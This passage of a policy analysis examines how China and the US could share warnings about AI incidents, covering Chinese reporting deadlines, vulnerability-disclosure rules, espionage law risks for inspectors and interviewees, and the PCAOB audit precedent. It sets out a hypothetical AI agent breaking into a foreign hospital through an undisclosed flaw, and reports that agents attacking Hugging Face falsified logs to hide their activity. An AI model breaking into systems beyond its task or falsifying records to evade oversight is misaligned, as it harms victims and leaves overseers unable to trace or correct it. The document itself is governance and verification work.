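In 2013 the United States and Russia avoided the problem of contacts by extending their nuclear risk reduction centres, linked since 1987, to inquiries about cyber incidents. According to a White House statement in the archive of the American Presidency Project, the centres are at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, and both have staff on duty around the clock. China and the United States agreed on a hotline for cybercrime requests in 2015, but a hotline is of little use if one side refuses to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February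 2023, the Pentagon reported that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What a Chinese company must report

The CAC can pass on a warning only if it hears about the incident. Under its Measures for the Administration of National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting, in force since 1 November 2025, companies that operate critical information infrastructure have one hour to tell their sector regulator and the police. Central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cybersecurity office, and other companies have four hours to tell the provincial CAC. If the incident is "major" or worse, a provincial CAC has one hour after receiving the report to inform the national CAC, and a sector regulator has half an hour to inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.

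The first report covers the affected system, the time and type of incident, the harm, and the steps taken so far. It should also cover the cause, the attacker's route and any flaws involved, but a company that does not yet know these can send the basic facts first. A full account is due within 30 days after the company has dealt with the incident. The measures provide for heavier penalties for late, false or missing reports, and lighter penalties or none for companies that took reasonable precautions and reported properly.

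These deadlines would be fast enough for an international warning, but officials wrote the measures for damage to networks and graded that damage by its effect on China. The deadlines apply only to the top three of four grades of incident. An incident reaches the lowest of those three, "relatively major", if it exposes the personal information of a million people or causes direct losses of 5 million yuan, among other tests. An agent that disabled a hospital in another country but left its developer's own systems unharmed might not count at all. Even if it did, a breach of 200,000 patients' records would be below the threshold for personal information, and nobody would know the hospital's losses four hours after discovery.

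The Network Data Security Management Regulations may cover the gap. They require a company that finds a security defect in its own network product or service to fix it and tell the authorities. The company has 24 hours to report a defect that endangers national security or the public interest. An AI agent that breaks into hospitals is arguably defective, and a diplomatic crisis arguably affects national security. But both points are open to interpretation, and a company's lawyers could spend the 24 hours debating them.

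American rules are no better suited to the channel. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It does not require anyone to notify the Chinese government. Triolo's advice that both governments need domestic reporting systems first therefore applies to the United States as much as to China.

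### Undisclosed software flaws

An AI agent that breaks into a foreign hospital's network may do so through a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. The hospital would especially want to know about the flaw, because other intruders could use it too, but China's rules restrict who may tell the hospital about it.

Three ministries issued the Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities in July 2021, effective that September. Makers of software and hardware must report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry's database within two days. People who find flaws in other companies' products generally may not publish them before a fix exists, and may not release tools for exploiting them. Article 9 also forbids them to give undisclosed flaws to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.

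If the example laboratory's agent used a flaw in American remote-access software, the exception for makers would let the laboratory tell the American company that wrote the software, but not the hospital, the US government or an inspectorate. A lawyer could argue that Article 9 doesn't cover confidential warnings, because it begins by regulating the publication of flaws. A company that relied on this argument would be taking a considerable risk, because the ban refers to providing information.

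In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging program that much of the internet relied on, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. This was lawful and normal practice among security researchers. The following month China's industry ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud on sharing threat information for six months, because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well. The 2021 rules place the two-day reporting duty on a product's maker, and Alibaba did not make Log4j. Other developers have probably concluded that it is safer to tell the ministry first, or at least at the same time.

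Foreign governments worry about what the ministry does with the software flaws reported to it. Microsoft suggested in its 2022 *Digital Defense Report* that the reporting duty had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more undisclosed flaws. The evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see which reports reach the intelligence services. Still, an American official who received a warning that did not describe the flaw would have to consider that a Chinese state body already knew about it. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, under a review process that the White House described publicly in 2017.

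### The first two days at the example laboratory

Suppose a customer asks an agent built on the example laboratory's model to collect prices for medical equipment. At 02:00 Beijing time on a Monday, the agent uses an undisclosed flaw in American remote-access software to enter an American hospital group's network and locks staff out of the patient records. An engineer notices the traffic at 05:00, stops the agent and saves the logs.

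Three hours is optimistic. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that intruders had attacked it. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). VOA reported that the agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The laboratory's engineer might therefore know at 05:00 that something had gone wrong but be mistaken about what it was.

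| Time | What the laboratory or the authorities must do | Does Chinese law set a deadline? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 05:00 | The laboratory stops the agent and preserves the evidence | It must act immediately |
| By 09:00 | It reports to the provincial CAC | Yes, if the event is an incident of the third grade or above |
| By 10:00 | The provincial CAC reports to the national CAC | Yes, if the incident is "major" or worse |
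| Later on Monday | The CAC tells the office that runs the channel, which decides whether to warn Washington | No |
| By 05:00 on Tuesday | The laboratory reports the agent's defect to its regulator | Yes, if the defect endangers national security or the public interest |
| By 05:00 on Wednesday | It reports any flaw in its own software that let the agent escape its controls | Yes |

If everyone interpreted the rules broadly and used all the time allowed, the CAC in Beijing would learn of the break-in eight hours after it happened. In Washington it would still be Sunday evening, and the hospital would have been without its records since the early afternoon. The next step, from the CAC to the foreign government, has no deadline and no designated official.

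The laboratory could warn the hospital much sooner by calling it. The ban on giving data to foreign courts and law-enforcement bodies would not apply to a private hospital. The time of the intrusion and the fact that an agent caused it are not personal data, and they are not "important data" unless the authorities have announced otherwise. The laboratory could not tell the hospital about the software flaw, but it could tell the software's maker, which could then alert the hospital. If American federal investigators joined the call, the laboratory would need approval to continue. Its managers would probably hesitate for a long time before doing any of this, because by calling they would admit responsibility for the damage, and the authorities in Beijing would later learn of the call.

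For a government warning, some facts are ready to send and others need clearance.

| Fact | Obstacle under Chinese law | Include in the first warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the intrusion, name of the hospital, type of attack | Probably none, unless an official classifies them | Yes |
| Whether the agent is still running | Probably none | Yes |
| The laboratory's server addresses | Probably none, if no person can be identified from them | Yes, because the hospital can block them |
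| Whether anyone intended the attack | The police or state security may classify an investigation | Yes, as a provisional statement |
| The undisclosed flaw | The 2021 rules bar companies from giving it to foreign bodies other than the maker | No, but the maker should get it the same day |
| The customer who set the task | Personal information, and possibly part of a criminal case | No |
| Full logs on 30,000 users | A security assessment, because 12,000 of them gave health details | No |
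| The model's cyber test results | An official may provisionally classify them | No |

A warning that used only the facts marked "yes" could be this short:

> At about 02:00 Beijing time on Monday, an AI agent run by a Chinese company entered the network of [hospital group] and locked its staff out. The company stopped the agent at 05:00. It has so far found no sign that anyone intended this. The hospital should block the addresses below and disconnect remote access until further notice. We will send an update within 12 hours.

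That paragraph contains no personal data and does not name the flawed product. But the advice to disconnect remote access gives a clue to where the flaw lies, so a nervous official might remove it, and the hospital would lose the most useful sentence in the message.

The official would need to know he was allowed to send the warning. Without a ruling in advance, he might provisionally classify even a short message and wait weeks for a decision on whether it was secret. China could prevent that by deciding before any incident that a standard form with only a few fields is not secret, and by naming the duty officer who may send it.

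Disclosure would be much harder if the agent was running in the leased hall. Telling Washington what the government agency was doing there would probably require approval to share a state secret. The laboratory might not know what the agent had been asked to do. Its statement that it had found no sign of intent would then be true but tell American officials very little, and only the agency's staff could give a fuller answer. The officials could not tell from the message alone whether the agent had been running in the leased hall.

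### The search for the origin of COVID-19

Health emergencies are the best test of how China shares information under pressure, because a binding treaty already covers them. Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a state that assesses an event as a possible international emergency has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). It must then keep supplying details such as laboratory results, the source of the risk, and the numbers of cases and deaths. If the WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, it can ask the state to verify the report, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply. Every country must also keep a contact point available at all times.

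On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. On 1 January it asked Chinese officials for information, and they replied on 3 January that there were 44 patients. The same day, China's National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission, according to the Chinese magazine Caixin. An Associated Press investigation found that government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by 2 January, but China released it only after a Shanghai team published a copy on 11 January.

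The early delays lasted days, but the dispute over the origin of the virus, which concerns the underlying records, has lasted years. A WHO-led team that visited Wuhan in early 2021 asked for anonymised individual data on the 174 earliest known patients, including what each had told investigators. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, told Reuters that Chinese officials provided only a summary. He did not know whether the reason was political or practical.

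Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, denied that his colleagues had concealed anything. He said Chinese law barred visitors from taking away or photographing some of the data, and Chinese officials also cited patients' privacy. But neither the Data Security Law nor the Personal Information Protection Law was in force during the visit, so officials must have relied on older rules or on policy. The WHO had also asked for anonymised data, which is the usual way to address privacy concerns. In July 2021 China rejected the WHO's plan for a second phase of research, which included audits of laboratories in Wuhan. Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of the National Health Commission, called the plan arrogant towards science.

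In June 2025, the WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens reported that most of the available evidence suggested COVID-19 had spread naturally from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group lacked the information to investigate a laboratory leak or rule one out. According to the WHO, China had still not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Other governments had also withheld the intelligence behind their claims of a leak.

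China says it has already shared what it had. On 31 December 2024, after the WHO repeated its request, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had immediately shared information about the outbreak and the virus's genome with the WHO. A government white paper in April 2025 defended China's record and argued that the search for the virus's origin should move to other countries, particularly the United States. The dispute remains unresolved because the two sides can disagree about whether providing summaries and access to papers in a meeting room counts as sharing.

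An AI channel would start from a weaker position than the WHO because it has no treaty duty, deadline or named contact. It would also face the same reluctance to hand over records that might establish blame. A short first notice reveals little, but detailed evidence could expose officials or a laboratory to punishment. The pandemic is therefore a fair guide to how China would respond to a request for the example laboratory's full logs. Beijing would probably offer a summary and let foreigners read some records in China.

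The comparison with Covid-19 fits the first warning less well. Nearly all the evidence about the earliest patients was in Wuhan, but a hospital abroad that an AI agent attacks has its own logs, and its security contractors may see the attack within minutes. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. A government that stayed silent about an AI incident would therefore be more likely to be exposed than one that stayed silent about a new disease, and it would have more reason to speak early. This depends on whether the victim can trace the agent, which is harder if the agent has falsified its trail or worked through rented servers in a third country.

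Evidence of an AI incident also disappears faster than evidence of a disease outbreak. China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies to keep network logs for at least six months. The WHO team studying the origins of COVID-19 reached Wuhan more than a year after the first known patients fell ill. If investigators took as long to reach the example laboratory, it could already have legally deleted its logs, unless the warning channel came with a duty to preserve them.

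## Protecting inspectors and the people they interview from espionage charges

If a foreign government did not believe China's account of the hospital attack, it would ask to send inspectors. At the example laboratory, they would copy records, look at equipment and question staff, all things a spy would also want to do. An agreement would make the visit lawful between the two governments, but not automatically under the Counter-Espionage Law. It would do even less to protect the Chinese engineers who answered the inspectors' questions.

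### What counts as espionage

Under Article 4 of the law, some forms of espionage depend on a link to an "espionage organisation", such as joining one, carrying out its tasks or, since the law's 2023 revision, seeking to work for it. The Ministry of State Security decides which organisations these are. A separate clause applies to all other foreign institutions and individuals, and to Chinese people who work with them. It covers stealing, prying into, buying or unlawfully providing state secrets, intelligence and, since 2023, other documents, data, materials and items related to national security or interests.

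The laboratory's chip counts and incident logs are probably not state secrets, but they could easily be "related to national security". The law does not define that phrase, and it can cover documents nobody has classified or marked. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, describes AI as "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" in an article translated by Cowhig (2026). His officials would have little trouble connecting a leading developer's files to national security.

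The Counter-Espionage Law refers serious cases to the Criminal Law, which has two relevant offences. The first is espionage in the narrow sense, meaning joining an espionage organisation or accepting its tasks. It carries ten years to life in prison, or three to ten years in less serious cases. The second is obtaining state secrets or intelligence for foreigners, or unlawfully supplying them to foreigners. Its text does not include the wider category of documents and data added to the Counter-Espionage Law in 2023, so a person who collected only that kind of material should face administrative penalties rather than prison.

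That limit gives inspectors little protection. In 2001 the Supreme People's Court interpreted "intelligence" as matters that bear on national security and interests and that are not public, or should not be. It also told judges that supplying an item with no secrecy marking can be a crime if the person knew, or should have known, that the item bore on national security and interests.

Under the official English text of the *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023), an individual whose espionage falls short of a crime faces up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the gains were larger. Companies face fines of up to 500,000 yuan, which can also rise with the gains, and can lose their licences. The same penalties apply to anyone who knows that another person is spying and gives that person information, premises or other help. The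 ministry can order a foreigner to leave, and a deported foreigner may not return for ten years. Its decision is final, but someone who contests a fine can ask for a review within 60 days and then has 15 days to sue.

Investigators can also search electronic devices, with the approval of the head of a city-level state security office. They had this power before 2023. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the 2023 revision added powers including summonses, body searches, access to financial records and bans on leaving or entering China, though other Chinese laws already contained most of them. A summons can last up to eight hours, or 24 in complicated cases. Provincial state security offices can stop anyone they suspect of espionage, including foreigners, from leaving the country.

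### A day's inspection at the example laboratory

Suppose an inspector visits the laboratory with the managers' consent but without any special arrangement under Chinese law, and copies the logs of the agent that attacked the hospital. An investigator could treat these business records as data related to national security if the customer was a state-owned company or if some entries show how the agent got past the defences of Chinese networks. He might then conclude that the laboratory had provided them unlawfully if it had not obtained approval to give data to foreign law enforcement or had skipped a security assessment. A breach of the data rules, normally punished with a fine, could thus supply the one element missing from an espionage case, that the data was provided unlawfully.

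She then photographs the server racks to check the number of chips. One picture shows the door of the leased hall, the cables running into it and a label naming the tenant, a government agency. That picture records where the agency keeps its computers and how they connect to the rest of the site.

Suppose an inspector visits a site where a laboratory uses 90,000 chips and a tenant rents the other 10,000. Asking an engineer who the tenant is would be the riskiest thing she does all day, because the tenant's use of the hall is probably a state secret. The verb in the Chinese statute, *citan*, means to pry or spy out, and a pointed question might count even if nobody answers. If the engineer does answer, he has told a state secret to a foreigner. Asking what the laboratory's own chips did in March would be much safer, but she needs both answers to account for all the computing power on the site.

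Paying for information would increase the risk of espionage charges. If the inspectorate hired a consultant to explain who the laboratory's customers were, an investigator could call it buying intelligence. Holding the results is a separate risk, because anyone who unlawfully possesses documents that are state secrets faces up to ten days' detention, even without a finding of espionage. The same article covers "specialized espionage equipment", and a suspicious official might try to apply that term to the inspectorate's sensors.

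The inspector would have a good defense against an espionage charge, because she came by invitation, worked in the open and reported to a body that China had joined. China is not known to have charged any treaty inspector with espionage. The danger is greater for people who help her and remain in China after the inspection ends.

### How officials have used their powers

Chinese officials raided several consultancies in 2023, and the best-documented case ended in a fine rather than an espionage charge. In March they closed the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local employees. The Beijing statistics bureau later fined the firm for carrying out "foreign-related statistical investigations" without approval in 37 projects between March 2019 and July 2022 (CNN, 2023). The firm was ordered to pay 10.69 million yuan (about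 $1.5 million), half of it confiscated income and half a penalty (Insurance Journal, 2023).

AP's *China fines US research firm $1.5 million in crackdown on information-gathering* (2023) noted that the bureau did not describe the 37 projects, and a fine for unapproved surveys does not explain why the state held five people. Mintz announced in March 2025 that all of them were free. All the projects predate the revised espionage law, so the case is weaker evidence about the new definition than its timing suggested. The fine also suggests that an inspectorate collecting chip numbers from 20 Chinese companies might count as running a foreign survey, so its agreement with China would need to settle the statistics rules as well.

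The case of Capvision, a Chinese firm that connects paying clients with experts, is closer to an interview programme. In May 2023 the state broadcaster CCTV showed officers searching Capvision's offices and reported that the firm had received more than $70 million from foreign companies between 2017 and 2020. CCTV also reported that a researcher at a state-owned company, identified only as Han, had answered clients' questions for money and received a six-year sentence for supplying state secrets and intelligence to foreigners. It did not name the clients. Han's position resembles that of an engineer interviewed by an inspector, except that the Chinese government had not agreed to his conversations.

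The third case ended in a conviction for espionage itself. Hiroshi Nishiyama had worked in China for about 20 years for the Japanese drug company Astellas Pharma when the authorities detained him in March 2023, shortly before he was due to go home. Prosecutors charged him in August 2024, and a Beijing court sentenced him on 16 July 2025 to three and a half years in prison, near the bottom of the range for less serious espionage. Jiji Press' *Astellas Employee Gets Over 3 Yrs for Spying in China* reported that the session took 15 minutes, and that the court excluded journalists but admitted the Japanese ambassador.

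The court did not announce what Nishiyama had done. A few days later, The Asia Business Daily's *Got Caught* relayed Japanese reports that he had given information about China to a Japanese government agency. Todaii, a language-learning site that reposts Japanese news, cited unnamed sources who said he had supplied information on politics and the economy for years, for pay, at the request of an intelligence agency. Neither the agency's name nor the content of the information was known. If the account is right, the recipient and the payment mattered more than how sensitive the facts were. An inspectorate that reports directly to Washington should worry about this, because intelligence agencies there would read its reports.

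Japanese media expect China to release the Astellas employee in mid-December 2026, according to Reuters' *Astellas employee jailed in China for espionage to be released in December*. By then he will have spent about three years and nine months in custody, longer than his sentence, probably because Chinese law counts only half the time a suspect spends under "residential surveillance at a designated location" toward a sentence. In security cases, police can hold people this way for up to six months and refuse them a lawyer.

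China's official position on foreign companies, as foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian put it after the Astellas verdict, is that "as long as they abide by the law, there is nothing to worry about." *China Convicts Employee of Japanese Drugmaker of Spying*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quotes him and counts at least 17 Japanese citizens held on spying allegations since 2015. Global Times' *China's penalties on Mintz Group in accordance with laws, regulations* defended the Mintz fine in similar terms.

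The published facts do not contradict Lin. Mintz may have needed a permit, and Nishiyama may have worked for an intelligence agency. But a company cannot stay within limits it doesn't know. In *Japan Firms in China More Wary after Astellas Worker Spy Ruling* (2025), a senior official at a Japanese manufacturer in Beijing told Jiji Press that nobody knew which of Nishiyama's actions had been the problem. Another Japanese manufacturer gives staff who travel to China phones with almost nothing on them. American espionage law is also broad, but prosecutors normally publish an indictment describing the alleged acts, so other people can learn from the case.

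### Immunity and its limits

Inspection treaties usually protect inspectors from arrest by granting them immunity. The verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1997, gives inspectors the personal inviolability of diplomats, so the host state may not arrest or detain them. Its criminal courts also cannot try them. Officials may not search inspectors' papers, rooms or approved equipment, except as the treaty's rules on checking equipment allow. Protection lasts from arrival to departure and continues afterwards for official acts, so an inspector who returned to China on holiday years later could not be charged over a question she had asked at work.

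The penalty articles of China's Counter-Espionage Law contain no exception for treaty inspectors, so an AI agreement would have to grant them diplomatic immunity. China's Criminal Law is compatible with this, since it leaves the cases of foreigners with such immunity to diplomatic channels.

The convention also gives some protection to the host state, which receives the inspectors' names in advance and can refuse any of them. Inspectors must respect the host state's laws, and the head of the organisation can waive their immunity if it would obstruct justice. Beijing would certainly use its right to refuse inspectors, and it would have reason to. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

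Other rules in the annex limit the situations that could lead to an espionage charge. Representatives of the host state or the facility take the photographs that inspectors request, and each side keeps a copy. At the example laboratory, an employee could point the camera away from the door of the leased hall. Inspectors may interview staff only with the host's representatives present. If those representatives call a question irrelevant but the team leader insists on it, the question goes to the host government in writing.

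The annex does not protect the people inspectors interview. Only people on the approved list have immunity. The list can include interpreters the inspectorate has designated as assistants, but not someone it hires locally for the day. The table applies the same rules to an AI inspection.

| Person | Immunity under rules like the convention's | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign inspector on the approved list | Yes, and afterwards for official acts | Removal from the list, or a charge over something outside the job |
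| Interpreter on the approved list | Yes, on the same terms | The same |
| Interpreter hired in China for the day | No | A search of their phone and notes, and a charge of helping a spy |
| Chinese staff in the inspectorate's Beijing office | Not from the inspectors' rules | A summons, an exit ban or detention |
| Engineer who answers questions | No | A charge of leaking or helping, and loss of permission to travel |
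| The laboratory | No | A fine or the loss of its licences |

The UN's 1946 convention on privileges is a possible model for protecting office staff. It gives UN officials immunity for what they say and do in their official work, even in their own country, and the General Assembly extended this to all staff except those recruited locally and paid by the hour. An AI agreement could do the same for the inspectorate's Chinese employees and interpreters. It could also require interpreters to keep their notes only on the inspectorate's devices, which immunity would protect from search.

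An agreement could not simply extend this kind of immunity to the laboratory's engineers. They hold most of the secrets China wants to keep, and the government would lose control of those secrets if it could never prosecute the engineers for talking to foreigners. The engineers need permission to answer particular questions and a way to prove they had it.

### Travel permits for AI researchers

Interviewing people abroad is one way to protect them, but China is making that harder. Staff whose work gives them access to state secrets have long needed approval to leave the country, and they still need it for a period after they change jobs. At the example laboratory, this would apply to the engineers who look after the leased hall if their work counts as secret, but probably not to colleagues who work only on the model.

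Since early 2026 the authorities have reportedly extended similar controls to people who may hold no state secrets. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May, describes founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek who now need approval to travel. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that companies have asked researchers to hand over their passports. According to a Lianhe Zaobao article reprinted by HK01, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. These reports all rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people need approval.

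A State Council regulation on leaving and entering China took effect on 15 September. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) presents its purpose as protecting travellers' rights and national security. Article 4 lets the commerce ministry and other departments bar a Chinese citizen from leaving if that person has broken rules on export control or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It limits exit bans for passport fraud to three years but sets no limit for technology cases. Article 6 requires written notice of the reasons and of how to appeal, except where notice might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The bilingual text is in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

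Song and Guan (2026) stress in a note from the law firm Han Kun, *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, that a person's occupation or employer is not sufficient reason for a ban under this rule. That is hard to reconcile with the reported list, unless the list works through employers and internal approval instead of formal bans at the border. As of 6 November, the consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no implementing rules and no reported use of the new power.

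Song and Guan also advise technology companies to ask whether a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. That question would arise if an engineer truthfully explained the laboratory's training methods to an inspector. The commerce ministry could decide that he had exported restricted technology without a licence and stop him from travelling, perhaps without telling him why, even if he were never charged with espionage.

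Beijing has reasons for these controls that are unrelated to inspections. The Lianhe Zaobao article cites an estimate by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that China lost a net 1,729 top AI researchers in 2025 while the United States gained 2,145. It also mentions earlier reports that officials feared travelling researchers might reveal China's progress or be detained abroad as bargaining chips. A short, supervised trip to speak to an inspectorate would add little to the loss of researchers, but it would revive the fears of disclosure and detention.

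### Whistleblowers

Interviews depend on inspectors knowing whom to ask, but whistleblower programmes would let employees approach the inspectorate themselves. Baker and colleagues count these programmes as a separate layer of verification that is ready to use because it needs no new technology. They recommend keeping the programmes narrow in scope and confidential, and they outline options for protecting whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them. How well a programme works would depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

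At the example laboratory, a secret training run on the 90,000 chips would last weeks and involve many engineers, any of whom might object. But the agency would probably staff the leased hall with a few people it had already vetted, so a whistleblower programme is weakest in the part of the site that other governments would most want to know about.

Under current Chinese law, an employee who reported the hall to a foreign body would probably be committing a crime. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would cancel confidentiality contracts that prevent such reports, but the State Secrets Law would still apply. Rewards would add to the danger by making the report look like a sale. The Counter-Espionage Law protects only informants who help the state security organs. They can ask for protection for themselves and their families, and the law bans retaliation against them. Someone who took part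 in espionage can also escape punishment by confessing. An engineer who regretted talking to an inspector would therefore have a strong incentive to report the inspector.

A Chinese office could receive the reports and pass them on, which would avoid the problem of foreign contact. That might work when a company had deceived its own government, but it would be useless when the government was behind the violation. Baker and colleagues want schemes that can withstand a state in such cases.

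### What a protected interview would need

The closest precedent comes from Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, and to take them and their families out of the country to do so. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only ten had agreed on its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Many of the others had wanted a witness or a tape recording, presumably so they could show their government what they had said. Blix still planned to ask for interviews abroad, but the war began before any took place.

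China would not accept the terms that the Security Council imposed on Iraq under threat of force, but the Iraqi case shows that a right to speak privately did little for people who expected to be questioned afterwards. An engineer in Hangzhou would want evidence from the officials who could punish him that he had stayed within his instructions.

The main protection would be a written release, issued before the interview. It would name the engineer and the date, list the permitted subjects, and state that the inspectors were acting under the agreement and that speaking to them was not espionage. That statement matters because the penalty for helping a spy applies to people who know that the other person is spying. Since several laws could apply to one answer, a release from the laboratory or its supervising ministry would not be enough. The release would have to bind the secrecy administration,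 the Ministry of State Security, the CAC and the commerce ministry. One office would need authority to sign for all of them, because an inspection that waited for four signatures would miss a 24-hour deadline.

The list of permitted subjects would need a rule for questions outside it. At the laboratory, the release might allow questions about how many chips the site holds, when they ran and who operates the cooling system, but not about the tenant's work. If the inspector asked about that work, the engineer would use an agreed sentence to say that the question was outside his release, and the question would go to the national authority in writing, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. His refusal would then count as the government's. Without such a rule, he would have to decide on the spot whether a question touched a state secret, which can take trained officials weeks.

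Deciding who should be in the room is harder. A Chinese official's presence would help protect the engineer against later accusations but make him less likely to admit to a violation. Recording the interview and giving him a sealed copy would let him prove what he said without the official present. The inspectorate could also interview a dozen employees chosen partly at random and report only combined findings, so the authorities could not tell who had revealed something. That would not work for the leased hall if only three people had ever been inside.

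The release would also have to protect the engineer after the interview. Prosecutors should not be able to use his answers against him unless he had lied, and the commerce ministry should not be able to treat them as an unlicensed export. Officers could still question him about other matters. Since a government could punish him quietly, by denying him a promotion or a travel permit, the inspectorate would need the right to meet him again after six months and after a year, and to learn whether he or his family had been refused permission to travel. It could then compare the dozen people interviewed with colleagues of the same rank who had not been. Because the criteria for refusing travel are secret, a single refusal would prove nothing, but refusals for ten of the twelve would be hard to explain if few of their colleagues had been refused.

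## Agreeing the terms of access: the US audit inspections

In 2022, American and Chinese officials agreed on how US inspectors could read accounting firms' sensitive files in China and question the people who wrote them. A company listed on an American stock exchange must have an outside auditor check its accounts. Since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises, has had to inspect those auditors wherever they are. Its inspectors pick a sample of finished audits, read the working papers (the auditors' record of the evidence they gathered) and interview staff. They do this in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for years they could not do it in China.

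### Nearly thirteen years of deadlock

In October 2009, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued confidentiality rules for companies listing abroad. Under these rules, a foreign regulator needed Chinese approval to inspect on site, and then had to let Chinese officials lead the inspection or rely on their results (Lee 2022, *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation Between U.S. PCAOB and Chinese Authorities*). According to a 2013 WilmerHale note, China refused inspections mainly on grounds of national sovereignty and state secrets.

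In 2012 the SEC began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of five large accounting firms, which had refused to hand over papers on Chinese clients under investigation. The firms argued that Chinese law forbade them to hand over the papers. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) identifies the 2012 proceedings as the start of the stalemate.

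The regulators had meanwhile tried smaller steps. American observers watched a Chinese inspection of an accounting firm in 2012. The following year, the two sides signed a memorandum under which China would supply working papers for American investigations. It did not cover routine inspections, and the law firm Han Kun notes that it excluded anything involving state secrets. In 2016 the two sides agreed on a pilot inspection of one mainland firm. The PCAOB could not finish it because Chinese authorities withheld some papers and blacked out parts of others, saying they contained sensitive information or state secrets.

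China then wrote its position into law. Article 177 of the Securities Law, as amended in 2019, bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in China. It also bars anyone from sending documents about securities business abroad without the consent of the CSRC and other relevant departments. But the same article lets the CSRC set up arrangements with foreign regulators, and the 2022 agreement later depended on that power.

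Chinese officials denied obstructing the inspections. Yi Huiman, then the head of the CSRC, told Caixin Global (2020) that China had never banned companies from giving working papers to foreign regulators, and the commission said it had repeatedly proposed joint inspections since 2019. Yi's statement was defensible if he meant that Chinese law required official consent for disclosure but did not prohibit it outright. The PCAOB objected to how officials used their power to give or withhold consent. According to Thomson Reuters, the PCAOB's 2021 report found that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing the papers before inspectors saw them.

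### The threat of delisting

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became American law on 18 December 2020. If the PCAOB found for three years in a row that a foreign government was preventing complete inspections, the SEC had to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the uninspected auditors. The PCAOB made its first such finding in December 2021, covering 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. The CSRC replied that the report did not objectively reflect China's efforts, according to China's State Council.

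About 200 Chinese companies risked being banned from trading in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) valued them at about $1.3 trillion, or 2.5% of the American stock market. The bans could begin in 2024, and the Senate had already passed a bill to bring them forward by a year. Because the bans would also have hurt American shareholders, the SEC might have kept postponing them if Congress had let it. The Congressional Research Service thinks the law probably prompted Beijing to negotiate.

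Some of the companies with the most sensitive files left the New York Stock Exchange instead. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina, Sinopec and China Life, announced that they would withdraw. Lee reads this as a sign that Beijing thought the security risks of sharing data outweighed the benefits of an American listing.

### What the two sides agreed

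On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the CSRC and China's finance ministry. Neither government published the text, reportedly at Beijing's request. Outsiders know it from summaries that differ slightly and from each side's accounts after the first inspections.

| Question | American account | Chinese account | Reported practice in autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the audits? | The PCAOB alone, without Chinese input | The two sides plan inspections together in advance | The PCAOB chose, and told the Chinese side after signing |
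| How do inspectors get the papers? | Complete, with nothing blacked out | Through the Chinese regulator | The Chinese authorities supplied them, and the PCAOB reported nothing missing |
| What happens to personal and other restricted data? | Inspectors view it under special conditions and may keep what they need | It goes through a special procedure | The CSRC gave certain data "proper treatment"; the PCAOB reported no redactions |
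| Who attends interviews? | The PCAOB has direct access to all relevant staff | Chinese officials take part and assist | The CSRC arranged the witnesses, and every requested interview took place |
| What may the Americans do with the information? | The SEC may use it for any of its purposes | Oversight concerns audit firms, not the companies they audit | The PCAOB has penalised audit firms |

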